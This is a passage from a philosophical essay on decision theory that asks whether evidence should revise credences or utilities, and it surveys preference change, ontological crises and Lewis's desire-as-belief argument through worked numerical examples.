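Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that anyone who has a belief is able, with her existing psychological mechanisms and skills, to revise it in response to relevant counter-evidence. If she lacks that ability, her state is something else, such as a supposition or a pretense. That would explain why we expect beliefs to respond to a test. But the claim is only about what believers can do, so a doctor who could have revised her credence but adjusted her utilities instead would satisfy it.

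The aim of belief explains why beliefs should change in response to evidence, but by itself it gives no reason why utilities must not. Drucker observes in *Changes in Attitude* that most of the requirements epistemologists propose connect attitudes of the same type, such as earlier and later credences, and asks whether all the correct requirements do. If some don't, learning a fact might require a change in a different type of attitude. Philosophers also disagree about how sensitive desires are to evidence. *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* argues that Alex Gregory, who takes desires to be beliefs about reasons, overestimates this sensitivity.

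Even if desires should respond to evidence about what is valuable, a positive test is not such evidence. The doctor's second table lowers the utility of leaving a healthy patient untreated from 100 to 20, though she learned nothing to suggest that health matters less than she had thought.

The new numbers don't give a stable ranking of the outcomes. In the second table, a treated infection (72) ranks above untroubled health (20). But the zero of the doctor's original scale was arbitrary, and we could have run the scale from −100 to 0. Untroubled health would then have started at 0 and a treated infection at −20. Multiplying by the likelihoods would have given 0 and −18, so health would still rank higher. Treating beats not treating by 5.4 points on either scale, so the decision is unaffected, but whether a treated infection ranks above good health depends on where we put the zero. This suggests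 that the second table includes the evidence in her utilities without showing any change in what she wants.

### Keeping utilities the same in every state

Savage's assumption of state-independent utilities seems to offer a shorter argument. Suppose the doctor will receive a fee whatever happens, and it is worth 10 points to her whether or not the patient is infected. After the utility update, it is worth 9 points if the patient is infected and 2 if the patient is healthy. Multiplying by likelihoods preserves state-independence only when the evidence is equally likely in every state, and then the evidence is irrelevant. So if utilities have to be state-independent both before and after the test, she must use the result to update her credences and not her utilities.

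This argument yields both halves of the usual rule, but it relies on a requirement that preferences alone don't support, as the rescaling identity showed. If the state-independent split is only a convention, then so is the rule that evidence changes beliefs and not utilities, which is close to what Vassend concludes. If the fee really does matter equally to the doctor in both states, we have a better reason to reject the 9 and the 2, namely that they are false. But that reason depends on her actual attitude to money, not on Savage's axioms.

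The requirement is also no help to someone whose utilities already depend on the state. Suppose the husband in Aumann's example reads a surgeon's report that is twice as likely if his wife will live as if she will die. Money was worth five times as much to him if she lives as if she dies, and updating his utilities would make it worth ten times as much. His utilities depend on the state either way, so he would need some other reason to keep the original ratio.

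### One set of credences for every decision

Even if updating credences and updating utilities lead to the same choices, one may be easier to carry out. Suppose that after the positive test the doctor must also decide whether to isolate the patient, which gains 30 points if the patient is infected and loses 10 if not. Isolation is worthwhile if her credence in infection exceeds 1/4. A doctor who has conditionalized can reuse her credence of 1/3 and will isolate the patient. A doctor who still has a credence of 0.1 must remember to multiply the 30 by 0.9 and the 10 by 0.2. If she forgets, she will not isolate the patient.

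In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked more broadly why rational preferences should divide into beliefs and values at all. Part of the question concerns independence, the axiom that lets us value what happens in each state separately. Without it, there would be no separate utilities for the doctor to multiply. The other part is why we describe preferences that satisfy independence with a probability function and a utility function. Vladimir Nesov had pointed out that two probability functions would work equally well. One gives the credence in each possible world, and the other is proportional to credence times utility, so their ratio recovers the utilities.

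Wei Dai thought the answer mattered because we accept that beliefs can be wrong but are more reluctant to say this of values. Dai's example was Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones, while treating their values with much more respect. In the clinic example, someone who took this approach could correct the utility-updating doctor's credence to 1/3 but keep her new utilities, and would then count the test result twice.

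Wei Dai's own tentative answer was that an agent with one probability function and one utility function does half as much updating as an agent with two probability functions, which has to conditionalize both whenever it learns something. That is correct, but an agent that updated only its utilities would also update just one function. A better reason to update credences seems to be that there are fewer of them. The doctor's table has two credences and four utilities, and with ten treatments it would have two credences and twenty utilities.

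Another reason is communication. Wei Dai suggested that evolution would have favoured people who shared a common prior as far as possible and differed mainly in their utilities. Someone with more information could then report her updated credence, and anyone who trusted her could use it. A colleague who thinks the side effects are much worse can still use the doctor's credence of 1/3, but can do little with her figures of 23.4 and 18. One commenter in the discussion made the related design point that beliefs kept free of values are easier to reuse in inference, counterfactual reasoning and planning. The commenter also suggested that sea slugs and robot vacuum cleaners don't separate the two because the benefit wouldn't justify the extra complexity.

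These are good reasons to build an agent that responds to evidence by changing its credences, and perhaps they explain why people do so. They don't show that an agent with enough memory would be irrational to change its utilities instead.

Some of the replies questioned whether people or animals have separate beliefs and values at all. Suppose a dog barks, is immediately jabbed with a hot poker, and barks less afterwards. We could say that it now values barking less, or that it still values avoiding pain and has learned that barking leads to pain. One participant insisted on the second description, arguing that an analysis in which basic values keep changing has drawn the line between values and beliefs in the wrong place. Another replied that the jab may simply have weakened the connections that trigger barking, without the dog separately recording what barking causes and how bad that is.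 If so, the dog has learned from experience without updating either a belief or a value.

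## Preference changes that information does not explain

The commenter who held that the jabbed dog had kept its values, and had only learned what barking leads to, was using a strategy that the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker had already applied to people. Their paper *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) proposed that basic tastes never change and are the same for everyone, and that people change their behaviour because they have new information or face new circumstances. They applied this view to apparently difficult cases, including addiction and fashion. Strohmaier and Messerli reconstruct the arguments about both in *Preference Change* (2023).

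Heroin users tend to take more over time, as if their taste for it were growing. Stigler and Becker say that the user wants euphoria, which heroin helps to produce. They assume that consuming euphoria runs down a stock of "euphoria capital", so later doses produce less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dose yields 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 units later. A user who wants 8 units throughout goes from 0.8 of a dose to 1.6. But if he cut back to 3 units because of the higher cost, he would need only 0.6 of a dose. So they also need demand to be inelastic, meaning that when the cost of euphoria doubles, the amount he wants falls by less than half. With both assumptions, heroin use rises while the taste for euphoria stays the same.

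Stigler and Becker explain fashion in a similar way. People who wore jackets with shoulder pads in the 1980s later stopped liking them, though they presumably learned nothing new about how the jackets looked. On Stigler and Becker's account, these people wanted social distinction all along, and shoulder pads provided it only while they were new in a way that others approved of.

### What it costs to keep tastes fixed

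The fashion story is fairly convincing, since many people who follow fashion would admit to caring what others think. The heroin story is less convincing because, as Strohmaier and Messerli point out, heroin interferes with the brain. If preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if the drug changed none of the basic ones. They make the same point about growing up and pregnancy.

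This doesn't refute Stigler and Becker, because a model with fixed tastes may still fit everything a heroin user does. They argued that no other approach is as general and powerful, but a model that lets tastes change is more general, since it includes fixed tastes as a special case. The advantage of assuming fixed tastes must be that it is simpler and stops us from inventing a change of taste whenever someone does something puzzling. The philosopher Richard Bradley replies that the beliefs we would have to invent instead may be just as arbitrary and no better supported by evidence.

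Franz Dietrich and Christian List describe the general strategy for explaining every apparent change of taste as a change in belief. We divide the alternatives finely enough that "a jacket with shoulder pads" becomes two alternatives, one that impresses people and one that doesn't. The agent's tastes can then stay fixed while their beliefs about which jacket they will get change. Dietrich and List object that the agent would need beliefs and preferences about a vastly larger set of alternatives, which is psychologically implausible.

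The changes would also have to look like learning. If an agent conditionalizes, her credence today equals the average of the credences she expects to have after learning more. Suppose the woman who loved loud parties at twenty had been certain then that she would prefer quiet evenings at forty. If that change had consisted only in learning how little parties are worth, she would already have been certain of this at twenty and would have preferred to stay in. A defender of fixed tastes therefore needs another explanation, perhaps that an older body gets less enjoyment out of a party. Stigler and Becker's appeal to euphoria capital is an explanation of this kind.

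Dietrich and List's theory lets preferences change when different properties of the alternatives come to motivate the agent. A student might care one day about having a great professor and the next day about how much mathematics a course contains. But the theory keeps fixed how the agent weighs each combination of properties. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a student who ranks every combination that includes mathematics below having no motivating property at all. Under the theory, she can never strictly prefer physics to a medical course with a great professor and no mathematics, whichever properties motivate her. They see no reason why rationality or psychology should rule out her becoming a keen mathematician.

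Bradley doubts that any preference is so basic that it would survive everything we might learn. Even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on certain beliefs. But a preference can be fundamental without being immune to information, as the example of the diver who lost her friend showed. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that some preferences must be fundamental, because a finite mind can't store an endless chain of preferences, each justified by the next, and a circular chain would justify nothing.

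### Bradley's three models

Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) compares three ways for preferences to change. In classical conditioning, only the agent's information changes, and her fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. In Jeffrey conditioning, her prior beliefs can change too, but her fundamental desires cannot. In generalised conditioning, all three can change.

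One example will do for all of them. A woman who loves loud parties is waiting to hear whether her neighbours will hold one on Saturday, and her credence that they will is 0.5. Her sister may visit, with a probability of 80% if there is a party and 20% if there isn't. Bradley works in Jeffrey's framework and gives desirability zero to anything the agent is certain of, since it isn't news. Positive numbers are then good news and negative numbers bad news. The last column shows her desirabilities after a change of taste:

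| | Credence | Old desirability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, sister visits | 0.4 | 11 | −9 |
| Party, no visit | 0.1 | 6 | −14 |
| No party, sister visits | 0.1 | −6 | 14 |
| No party, no visit | 0.4 | −11 | 9 |

At first, a party has an average desirability of 10, and no party has an average desirability of −10. A visit is worth 5 points more than no visit, whether or not there is a party.

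Suppose the neighbours confirm the party. This is classical conditioning, and *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) gives the rule for desirabilities. The new desirability of anything is the old desirability of having it together with the party, minus the old desirability of the party. A visit is now worth 11 − 10 = 1 and no visit 6 − 10 = −4, so the gap between them is still 5 points.

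If she only hears hammering that might be someone building a stage, her credence in the party might rise to 0.8. Jeffrey conditioning applies here because the evidence leaves her uncertain. Bradley subtracts the same constant from the desirability of each possibility to bring the average back to zero. Here the constant is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, which measures how much better her prospects have become. A party now has desirability 4 and no party −16, so she still prefers the party by 20 points.

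Now suppose that she learns nothing but comes to hate noise. Her credences stay the same, and the desirability of a party falls from 10 to −10. Generalised conditioning tells her how to adjust everything else. Strohmaier and Messerli give the two equations from Bradley's 2017 book:

Q(β) = Σᵢ P(β | αᵢ) × Q(αᵢ)

W(β) = Σᵢ [V(β | αᵢ) + W(αᵢ)] × Q(αᵢ | β)

P and V are the old credences and desirabilities, and Q and W are the new ones. The cells α₁, α₂, … are propositions that exclude each other and cover every possibility, here "party" and "no party". β is any proposition whose new values we want, such as "my sister visits", and Σᵢ means the sum over all the cells. P(β | αᵢ) is the old credence in β given αᵢ, and Q(αᵢ | β) is the new credence in αᵢ given β. V(β | αᵢ) is the old desirability of β given αᵢ, which Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, defines as the desirability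 of both together minus that of αᵢ alone.

The first equation leaves the credence in a visit at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second requires the new desirability of no party, which must be 10 because the two cells are equally likely and their desirabilities must average zero. A visit had a conditional desirability of 11 − 10 = 1 given a party and −6 + 10 = 4 given no party. Its new desirability is therefore (1 − 10) × 0.8 + (4 + 10) × 0.2 = −4.4, down from 7.6.

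The news that her sister is coming used to be welcome and now isn't, although she is as fond of her sister as ever. A visit is still worth 5 points more than no visit, with or without a party, but it makes a party more likely. The change in her attitude to the news is derived from a fundamental change in her attitude to parties.

The rule holds the agent's preferences within each cell fixed. Bradley observes that this can fail, for example when someone learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. It would also fail here if the woman had stopped liking her sister's company at parties, and we would then need smaller cells. If we used all four rows of the table as cells, the equations would permit any new desirabilities that averaged zero. They keep an agent consistent after a change of taste, but barely limit which changes she may make. She can also return from the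 new column to the old one by the same rule, as long as no cell's credence has fallen to zero.

### Changing as little as possible

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson does try to limit the change. He adapted a theory of belief revision to preferences, and his model uses rankings instead of credences and utilities. It allows four basic operations. In revision the agent adopts a new comparison between two alternatives, and in contraction she gives one up. Addition brings a new alternative into the ranking, and subtraction removes one. Each operation should change her preferences as little as possible. A simple way to measure the change is to count the comparisons that hold only before it or only after it.

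Suppose a reader ranks *Dune* above *Emma* and *Emma* above *The Lord of the Rings*. She rereads *The Lord of the Rings* and now prefers it to *Dune*. If she changed nothing else, her preferences would be circular. She could move *The Lord of the Rings* to the top or *Dune* to the bottom, but either would reverse two of her three comparisons, so counting reversals doesn't determine which to move. Hansson adds a list of alternatives that the experience has "loosened", which should move first. If rereading loosened only her view of *The Lord of the Rings*, it goes to the top and *Emma* stays below *Dune*.

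Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares this model with Bradley's. He objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic, neglects an important mechanism of change and disregards relevant information. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, part of his complaint is that Bradley has no measure of similarity between desirability functions. When the woman turned against parties, their desirability could have fallen to −1 instead of −10, and Bradley's equations don't favour the smaller change.

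It isn't obvious that they should. Grüne-Yanoff's reasons for conservatism are that revising preferences takes effort, that people may have worked hard to form the ones they have, and that plans and personal identity depend on some stability. These are good reasons not to change preferences more than one has cause to. But if the woman really has come to hate noise, it would be odd for her to dislike parties only slightly because she used to love them. The size of a change is also harder to measure for desirabilities than for rankings, since the unit of the scale is arbitrary both before and after the change.

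Neither Bradley nor Hansson says when a preference will change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe two medical students who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly and see the same patient die. Neither learns anything relevant, but one switches to physics and the other doesn't. They suggest that the student who doesn't switch is more committed to her preference, and that commitment is distinct from strength. For example, most people would do little to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but it would take something like a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

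### Better and worse changes

Spohn (2009), in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, argues that the usual models leave out something important. He means models of how to decide when one foresees a preference change, not models of the change itself. Economists represent such a decision as a tree, in which each later stage of the person has its own credences and utilities. Spohn presents pairs of stories that he thinks have the same tree but call for different choices.

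In one story he has a 50% chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 2 if he has it and −2 if he doesn't, while going untreated is worth −10 if he has it and 2 if he doesn't. A cheap test has a 50% chance of telling him whether he has the disease and otherwise tells him nothing, so he should clearly take it. In the other story his train leaves at 8 or at 11, with equal probability, and leaving home early or late has the same utilities as treatment or no treatment. If he doesn't write both times down, there is a 50% chance that by morning he will have forgotten one and be sure of the other, so he should clearly write them down. But Spohn says the same decision tree represents both the test and the forgetting.

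This pair of stories doesn't seem to work, because the agent's present beliefs are enough to tell them apart. Spohn's tree gives him no chance of becoming certain of something false. That is right for the test, which raises his expected utility from 0 to 1. But someone who forgets a departure time is as likely to be sure of the wrong time as the right one. A quarter of the time he will be sure of 11 and leave late, which has an expected utility of −4 by his present credences. Otherwise he will leave early, which has an expected utility of 0. Forgetting therefore has an overall expected utility of −1.

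His other two stories concern changes in taste, which changes in belief don't explain. In the first, he sees a €3,000 holiday in a glossy brochure one evening and wants it. He can resolve to book it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether he still wants it. In the second, he is about to walk down a street where hawkers sell ornaments he doesn't want. He can resolve to ignore them, or listen and perhaps end up wanting to buy. In both cases he can protect his present preference or expose it to a 50% chance of reversal. Many people would sleep on the holiday and ignore the hawkers.

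Spohn suggests that the missing factor is whether the person regards the later situation as better or worse for making the decision. People decide better after a night's sleep and worse under pressure from a persistent salesman. One could try to capture this in the utilities by treating "buying under pressure" as a separate outcome. Spohn accepts that such redescriptions are possible but expects new counterexamples. His point also applies to Bradley's equations, which treat sobering up and being seduced exactly alike. Accuracy gives us a standard for ranking states of belief, but for tastes Spohn relies on the person's own judgment, and he says that building this into a model would be much more complicated.

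### When the old outcomes no longer describe the world

So far the agent has always known the possible outcomes. But the doctor deciding whether to treat an infection might find out that some patients are carriers, who have the organism but feel well. Her table has no column for carriers, and none of her utilities applies to them, so she can't just keep the utilities she has.

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015, an earlier draft of the 2017 book) considers standard Bayesian theory essentially correct for agents who know all the relevant options and possibilities, and tries to extend it to agents who don't. His rule for growing awareness is conservative. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, she should keep her old attitudes as attitudes conditional on the old possibilities. If the doctor gives carriers a credence of 0.2, she should divide the other 0.8 between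 infected and healthy patients in the old ratio of one to nine, giving 0.08 and 0.72. Her four old utilities should also keep their relative sizes.

The rule doesn't specify how bad it is to leave a carrier untreated. New options raise a similar problem. If she hears of a second drug with a different side effect, she must judge how bad that side effect is, and her old preferences may not cover it. Hansson's operation of addition lets her add the drug to her ranking, but she still has to decide where it goes.

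Keeping old attitudes can even be a mistake if the new possibility was previously included in an old one. Suppose she had been counting carriers as healthy, and had given a utility of 100 to leaving healthy patients untreated. She now thinks that a fifth of these patients are carriers, for whom going untreated has a utility of only 60. Keeping the group's average at 100 would mean raising the utility for completely clear patients to 110, because 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 110 = 100. It is more sensible to keep the utility for clear patients at 100 and let the average fall to 92, because she was picturing clear patients when she chose the number and her attitude to leaving them untreated hasn't changed.

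In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a way to fill in missing utilities. An ontological crisis arises when an agent replaces its model of the world but its goals still refer to things in the old model. De Blanc treats a model as a set of states, plus rules for how the agent's actions change the state and what the agent observes. He looks for a probabilistic matching between the states of the two models that makes them behave as similarly as possible. He then gives each new state the average utility of the old states it matches.

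Suppose this kind of matching pairs carriers 30% with infected patients and 70% with healthy ones. Treating a carrier is then worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 90 = 87, and not treating one is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70. With her new credences, treating is worth 88.6 overall and not treating 86, so she should treat. If the match with infected patients were below about 16%, she should not treat.

Whether this translates her values or changes them depends on what the percentages mean. If 30% of untreated carriers later fall ill just like other infected patients, and the rest stay well, then 70 is the expected utility of leaving a carrier untreated, and she has applied her old values to new facts. But if 30% only measures how closely carriers resemble infected patients in the two models, then 70 can't be justified this way. The resemblance might come from testing positive, which she doesn't care about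 in itself. Someone who valued the salvation of souls, and then adopted a model of the world without souls, would still get a utility for every state from the closest match. That looks more like acquiring new values than translating old ones.

### Doing without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski suggests that the problem comes partly from asking too much of a utility function. He criticizes a view he calls reductive utility, though he admits he hasn't seen anyone defend it in writing. On this view, a utility function assigns a number to each possible world, meaning a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a computer must be able to calculate that number to any desired precision. An agent that cares about beauty would need a way to detect it in an arrangement of quarks, and a new way whenever its theory of physics changed.

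Demski prefers Bolker's version of Jeffrey's framework, which doesn't need complete worlds. Its propositions can be about anything the agent can consider, including tables as well as quarks. Desirabilities must still average correctly, but the agent doesn't have to calculate them from the most detailed descriptions, and there may be no such descriptions, since any description might allow further detail. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* makes a related case for preferring this framework to Savage's, arguing that it can represent an agent's beliefs about itself without requiring the agent to consider events it believes are impossible.

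Demski also wants to allow for preferences that no computer could evaluate world by world. Suppose that pressing a button is worth 10 on whatever day the agent does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that searched an endless history for the day of the press would never stop if there wasn't one. But the agent can manage with credences. Say it starts with a credence of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, its credence that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to about −3.3. After two days they are 1/5 and −6. It never has to inspect a whole history. (It should of course press the button at once.)

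One reviewer of the essay objected that the credences may be no easier to compute. Suppose the button gets pressed if and when a randomly chosen computer program halts. We can compute the chance of a press on any given day, but no computer can calculate the chance that the button will ever be pressed. The reviewer also thought that Jeffrey's framework offers only a hint of a solution to ontological crises, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how to update their desirabilities. Demski hopes to answer such worries with logical induction, a theory of how a computer can hold reasonable credences about mathematical questions it hasn't settled. He concedes that an agent of this kind could keep expecting to press the button and never press it.

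The reviewer would rather keep a utility function and define it over familiar things such as people. The agent would then learn from new physics how people work without changing what it values. Demski replied that human values don't belong to any one way of describing the world. Someone may think about a problem sometimes as an economist and sometimes as a hippie, and reconciling the two views takes philosophical work that may never be finished.

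Both proposals avoid the need for translation as long as the old concepts survive. Learning that patients are made of atoms gives the doctor more propositions to consider, but "the patient recovers" keeps its meaning and can keep its desirability. Carriers are a harder case. If she wonders whether it is bad to harbour an organism that will never do any harm, she can make a desirability of either 70 or 95 for leaving such a patient untreated coherent with the rest of her attitudes. She had no view about carriers before, so picking one of these values doesn't involve translating an old value or giving one up.

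## Whether utilities are beliefs about what is good

The doctor could coherently assign a desirability of either 70 or 95 to leaving a harmless carrier untreated, but she may feel that one number is right and that she doesn't yet know which. If so, her utilities depend on her beliefs about what is good, and she should revise them in response to evidence, as she does her other beliefs.

The best-known argument against this idea comes from David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988). Lewis imagines an opponent who describes a hiring decision. Neiss is an old friend and a pleasant colleague. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. A voter reluctantly chooses Meane because she believes that this appointment would be good, all things considered. The opponent concludes that her belief has moved her against her desires. Lewis answers, following Hume, that only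 desires move us, but that some desires are cold. The voter wants to hire the best philosopher, even though she feels no enthusiasm for doing so.

Lewis states the opposing view as the desire-as-belief thesis:

V(A) = P(A is good)

On this view, a rational agent desires A exactly as much as she believes that A would be good. Desirability, V, runs from 0 to 1, so a voter who is 70% confident that hiring Meane would be good must give it a desirability of 0.7. "Good" could mean "satisfies my considered desires", so even someone who denies that there are objective values might accept the thesis.

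### Lewis's argument

Lewis gave a simpler version of his argument in *Desire as belief II* (1999), which first appeared in 1996. We can set it out with four premises:

- Desire-as-belief: V(A) = P(A is good), both before and after the agent learns something.
- Invariance: learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is.
- Fixed meaning: "A is good" is one proposition, separate from A, whatever the agent believes and desires.
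- Conditionalization: the agent could learn any proposition she hasn't ruled out, and she responds by conditionalizing.

Suppose the agent learns A. By conditionalization, her credence in "A is good" becomes her old credence in it given A. By desire-as-belief, this is now the desirability of A. By invariance, the desirability of A is still what it was before, which was her old credence in "A is good". So the two old credences must have been equal:

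P(A is good given A) = P(A is good)

In other words, A and "A is good" must be independent. That is already odd, because it means nothing can be evidence for its own goodness. In Piller's *Doing What Is Best*, John comes to a party only if he is in a good mood, in which case the party will be a success. John's arrival is surely evidence that his arrival is good.

Lewis's main point is that even an agent who starts with independence can't be sure of keeping it. Suppose the voter thinks Meane has a 50% chance of getting the job and, independently, that there is a 50% chance that this would be good:

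| | Hiring Meane is good | Hiring Meane is not good |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Meane does not | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A well-informed colleague then tells her that if Meane doesn't get the job, the department will have missed a good appointment. This tells her that at least one of the two propositions is true, which rules out the bottom right cell and raises the probability of each of the other three to 1/3. Her credence that hiring Meane is good is now 2/3, but her credence in this given that Meane gets the job is still 1/2. If she next hears that Meane got the job, her credence that the appointment is good will fall from 2/3 to 1/2. According to desire-as-belief, her desire for the appointment must fall too, which would violate invariance.

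Other evidence can have the same effect as the colleague's remark. In Pacuit (2011), in *Rationality*, the agent learns instead that the two propositions are not both true. With the same starting table, her credence that hiring Meane is good would be 1/3, but zero given that Meane gets the job.

### Which premise to give up

Piller suspects that the argument proves too much. If someone works out which option is best, by whatever standard, and wants it for that reason, their desire seems to match a belief. If this is possible, either at least one premise is false or the thesis needs a better formulation.

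In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance because it conflicts with Jeffrey's reading of desirability as news value. Someone who is almost sure to survive the day won't be very excited to hear that she will. Likewise, for the woman who loved loud parties, the desirability of a party fell from 10 to 0 once the neighbours had confirmed it.

Lewis defended invariance by considering complete possibilities, each of which includes a hypothesis about what is good. He wrote that if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer forever, that would be good, whatever we actually think of pain. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would have to include a claim about its own goodness. They see no reason why a defender of desire-as-belief must accept such propositions.

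Their case against invariance depends on resetting the zero of the scale each time the agent learns something. The woman who hears that the party will go ahead still likes parties as much as she did before. If the zero stays fixed, invariance follows from Jeffrey's averaging formula. Stefánsson says in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Jeffrey and Joyce both accepted a thesis that implies invariance.

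Resetting the zero also gives the same neutral desirability to everything the agent becomes certain of. Desire-as-belief then has the strange consequence that she must have the same credence that each of these things is good. Someone who learns that a friend has recovered and that a stranger has died would have to be as confident that the death was good as that the recovery was. So giving up invariance doesn't seem enough to save the simple thesis, unless "good" also changes its meaning.

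Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, propose such a change of meaning. Lewis assumes that there is one proposition "A is good" for all states of mind. Hájek and Pettit suggest that there is some such proposition for each state of mind, but perhaps not the same one. If "hiring Meane is good" means "I approve of hiring Meane", its content depends on the speaker and the speaker's attitudes. After the colleague's remark, the voter's credence in the old proposition is 2/3, but her desire could match her credence in a new one.

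Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, since we can nearly always find some proposition with the required credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy reply can still succeed, and that some ethical theories give independent reasons for the shift. For example, many consequentialists think the right act is the one that maximizes expected goodness by the agent's own credences, so rightness depends on what the agent believes.

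A familiar objection is that if "good" means "I approve", two voters who argue about Meane are only reporting their own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the voters can still treat the difference as a sign that one of them has made a mistake, if they assume their minds work alike. This reading of "good" also raises a problem for revising utilities. Conditionalization determines a voter's new credence in the old proposition, but not which proposition should replace it. Her desires might match her beliefs at every moment even if no evidence had guided the change.

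Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, keeps invariance but denies that A and "A is good" are separate propositions. He argues that, if desire-as-belief is true, credence in "A is good" must equal credence that a good state of affairs obtains, given A. Learning A then doesn't change this credence, which already assumes A. But this conflicts with an earlier result by Lewis, which Campbell notes is controversial, that no proposition can have a credence that always equals a conditional credence of this kind. If the result is correct, the voter's desire still depends on her beliefs, but there is no single proposition in which her credence always equals the strength of that desire.

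Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restrict what the agent can learn. They build each possible world from a factual state and an evaluative state, and set its probability to the product of the two states' probabilities. Learning a purely factual proposition then never changes a credence about value, so independence still holds. The colleague's remark about Meane caused a problem because it mixed fact with value. If facts and values are correlated, as they are when John comes to the party, Bradley and List think we should no longer expect invariance to hold.

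Their construction would be implausible for most everyday desires. A commuter who hears about roadworks should have a weaker desire to take the bus, although the news is purely factual. Bradley and List think the least objectionable version of desire-as-belief applies only to complete descriptions of the facts. This restriction seems right, and such descriptions resemble Savage's outcomes, whose utilities don't change in response to ordinary news.

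The remaining option is to change the desire-as-belief equation. Huw Price suggested that V(A) should equal the credence that A is good given A. In his example, which Piller retells, Price is the heir of a rich aunt, Agatha, and cares only about money. He thinks her death would be good if and only if he would inherit a fortune, which he won't in a recession. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a recession has a 50% chance, and that Agatha, who would hate to die in a bad market, has a 25% chance of dying if there is a recession and a 75% chance if there isn't. Price's credence that her death would be good is then 0.5. But if she dies, there is a 75% chance that there is no recession, so Jeffrey's formula and Price's equation both give her death a desirability of 0.75.

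The new equation also removes the contradiction in the hiring case, because the desirability of the appointment to the voter stays at 1/2 throughout. On Campbell's reconstruction, Lewis complained that Price's thesis amounts to saying that all rational agents desire the same objective good. Lewis did not try to refute that view, but called it "not the right form of anti-Humeanism".

Both equations treat goodness as all or nothing, and Bradley and Stefánsson show why this fails. In their example, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. We are 99% sure that saving Ann would be good, and we find saving both about twice as desirable as saving her alone. The simple thesis would then require a credence of about 1.98 that saving both is good. To keep that credence from exceeding 1, our credence that saving Ann is good would have to be no more than about 1/2, or about 1/6 with six friends in the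 water.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis that allows for degrees of goodness. The desirability of A is the expected goodness of the world given A, which is the sum of each possible degree of goodness multiplied by its credence given A. If the world has goodness 2 when both friends survive and 1 when only Ann does, the news that both are safe is twice as desirable as the news that only she is. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula once we sort possible worlds by how good they are. Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept it, since they can still disagree about whether people's desires determine how good a world is.

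### Uncertainty over utility functions

Value uncertainty turns expected goodness into a method for revising utilities. The agent considers several candidate utility functions, u₁, u₂ and so on, and spreads her credence over which is correct. Her own utility for an outcome x is the average:

U(x) = P(u₁ is correct) × u₁(x) + P(u₂ is correct) × u₂(x) + …

When she gets evidence about the candidates, she conditionalizes, and her utilities change with her credences while the candidates stay fixed. If an outcome is evidence about value, she uses her credences conditional on that outcome, as Price recommended, so Lewis's contradiction doesn't arise.

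Suppose the doctor is unsure how much weight to give a patient's discomfort. Treating a healthy patient is worth 96 on a lenient view and 86 on a strict view. The two views agree about the other three outcomes in her table. Her credence in the lenient view is 0.4, so her utility for treating a healthy patient is 0.4 × 96 + 0.6 × 86 = 90, the figure in her original table. Her credence in infection is 0.1, so not treating has an expected utility of 90 and treating has 89.

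She then consults a colleague whose moral judgment she respects. She thinks the colleague has a 90% chance of favouring the lenient view if it is correct and a 40% chance if it isn't. The colleague favours it. Her credence in the lenient view rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.24) = 0.6, and her utility for treating a healthy patient rises to 92. This brings the score for treating to 90.8, so she treats, although her credence in infection hasn't changed.

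Her utilities are now the same as if the side effects had started to bother her less, and you couldn't tell from her answers to questions about gambles on the four outcomes that she had learned something instead.

The learning version does constrain what she can expect beforehand. The colleague had a 40% chance of favouring the strict view, which would have lowered her credence in the lenient view to 0.1 and her utility to 87. The average of the possible results, 0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 87, is 90, exactly where she started. Asking was still worthwhile. If she consults the colleague, her expected score is 0.6 × 90.8 + 0.4 × 90 = 90.48, compared with 90 if she doesn't. (Another agent might have a motive to pick advisers who will push its values in a direction it likes.)

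Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, applies the same idea to changes over a lifetime. Effie, who is 20, is deciding whether to become a soldier. One candidate utility function assigns soldiering 9 and the other assigns it 1, and both assign civilian life 5. She has a credence of 0.5 in each candidate, so she is indifferent. She expects that by 30 she will be 90% confident in one of them, with equal chances of it being either, and soldiering will then be worth either 8.2 or 1.8 to her. These average 5, so she gets the same answer whether she uses her present values or averages over her future ones. Pettigrew proves that this holds whenever an agent's credences equal the average of her expected future credences and the correct utility function is independent of the state of the world.

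### What the method needs

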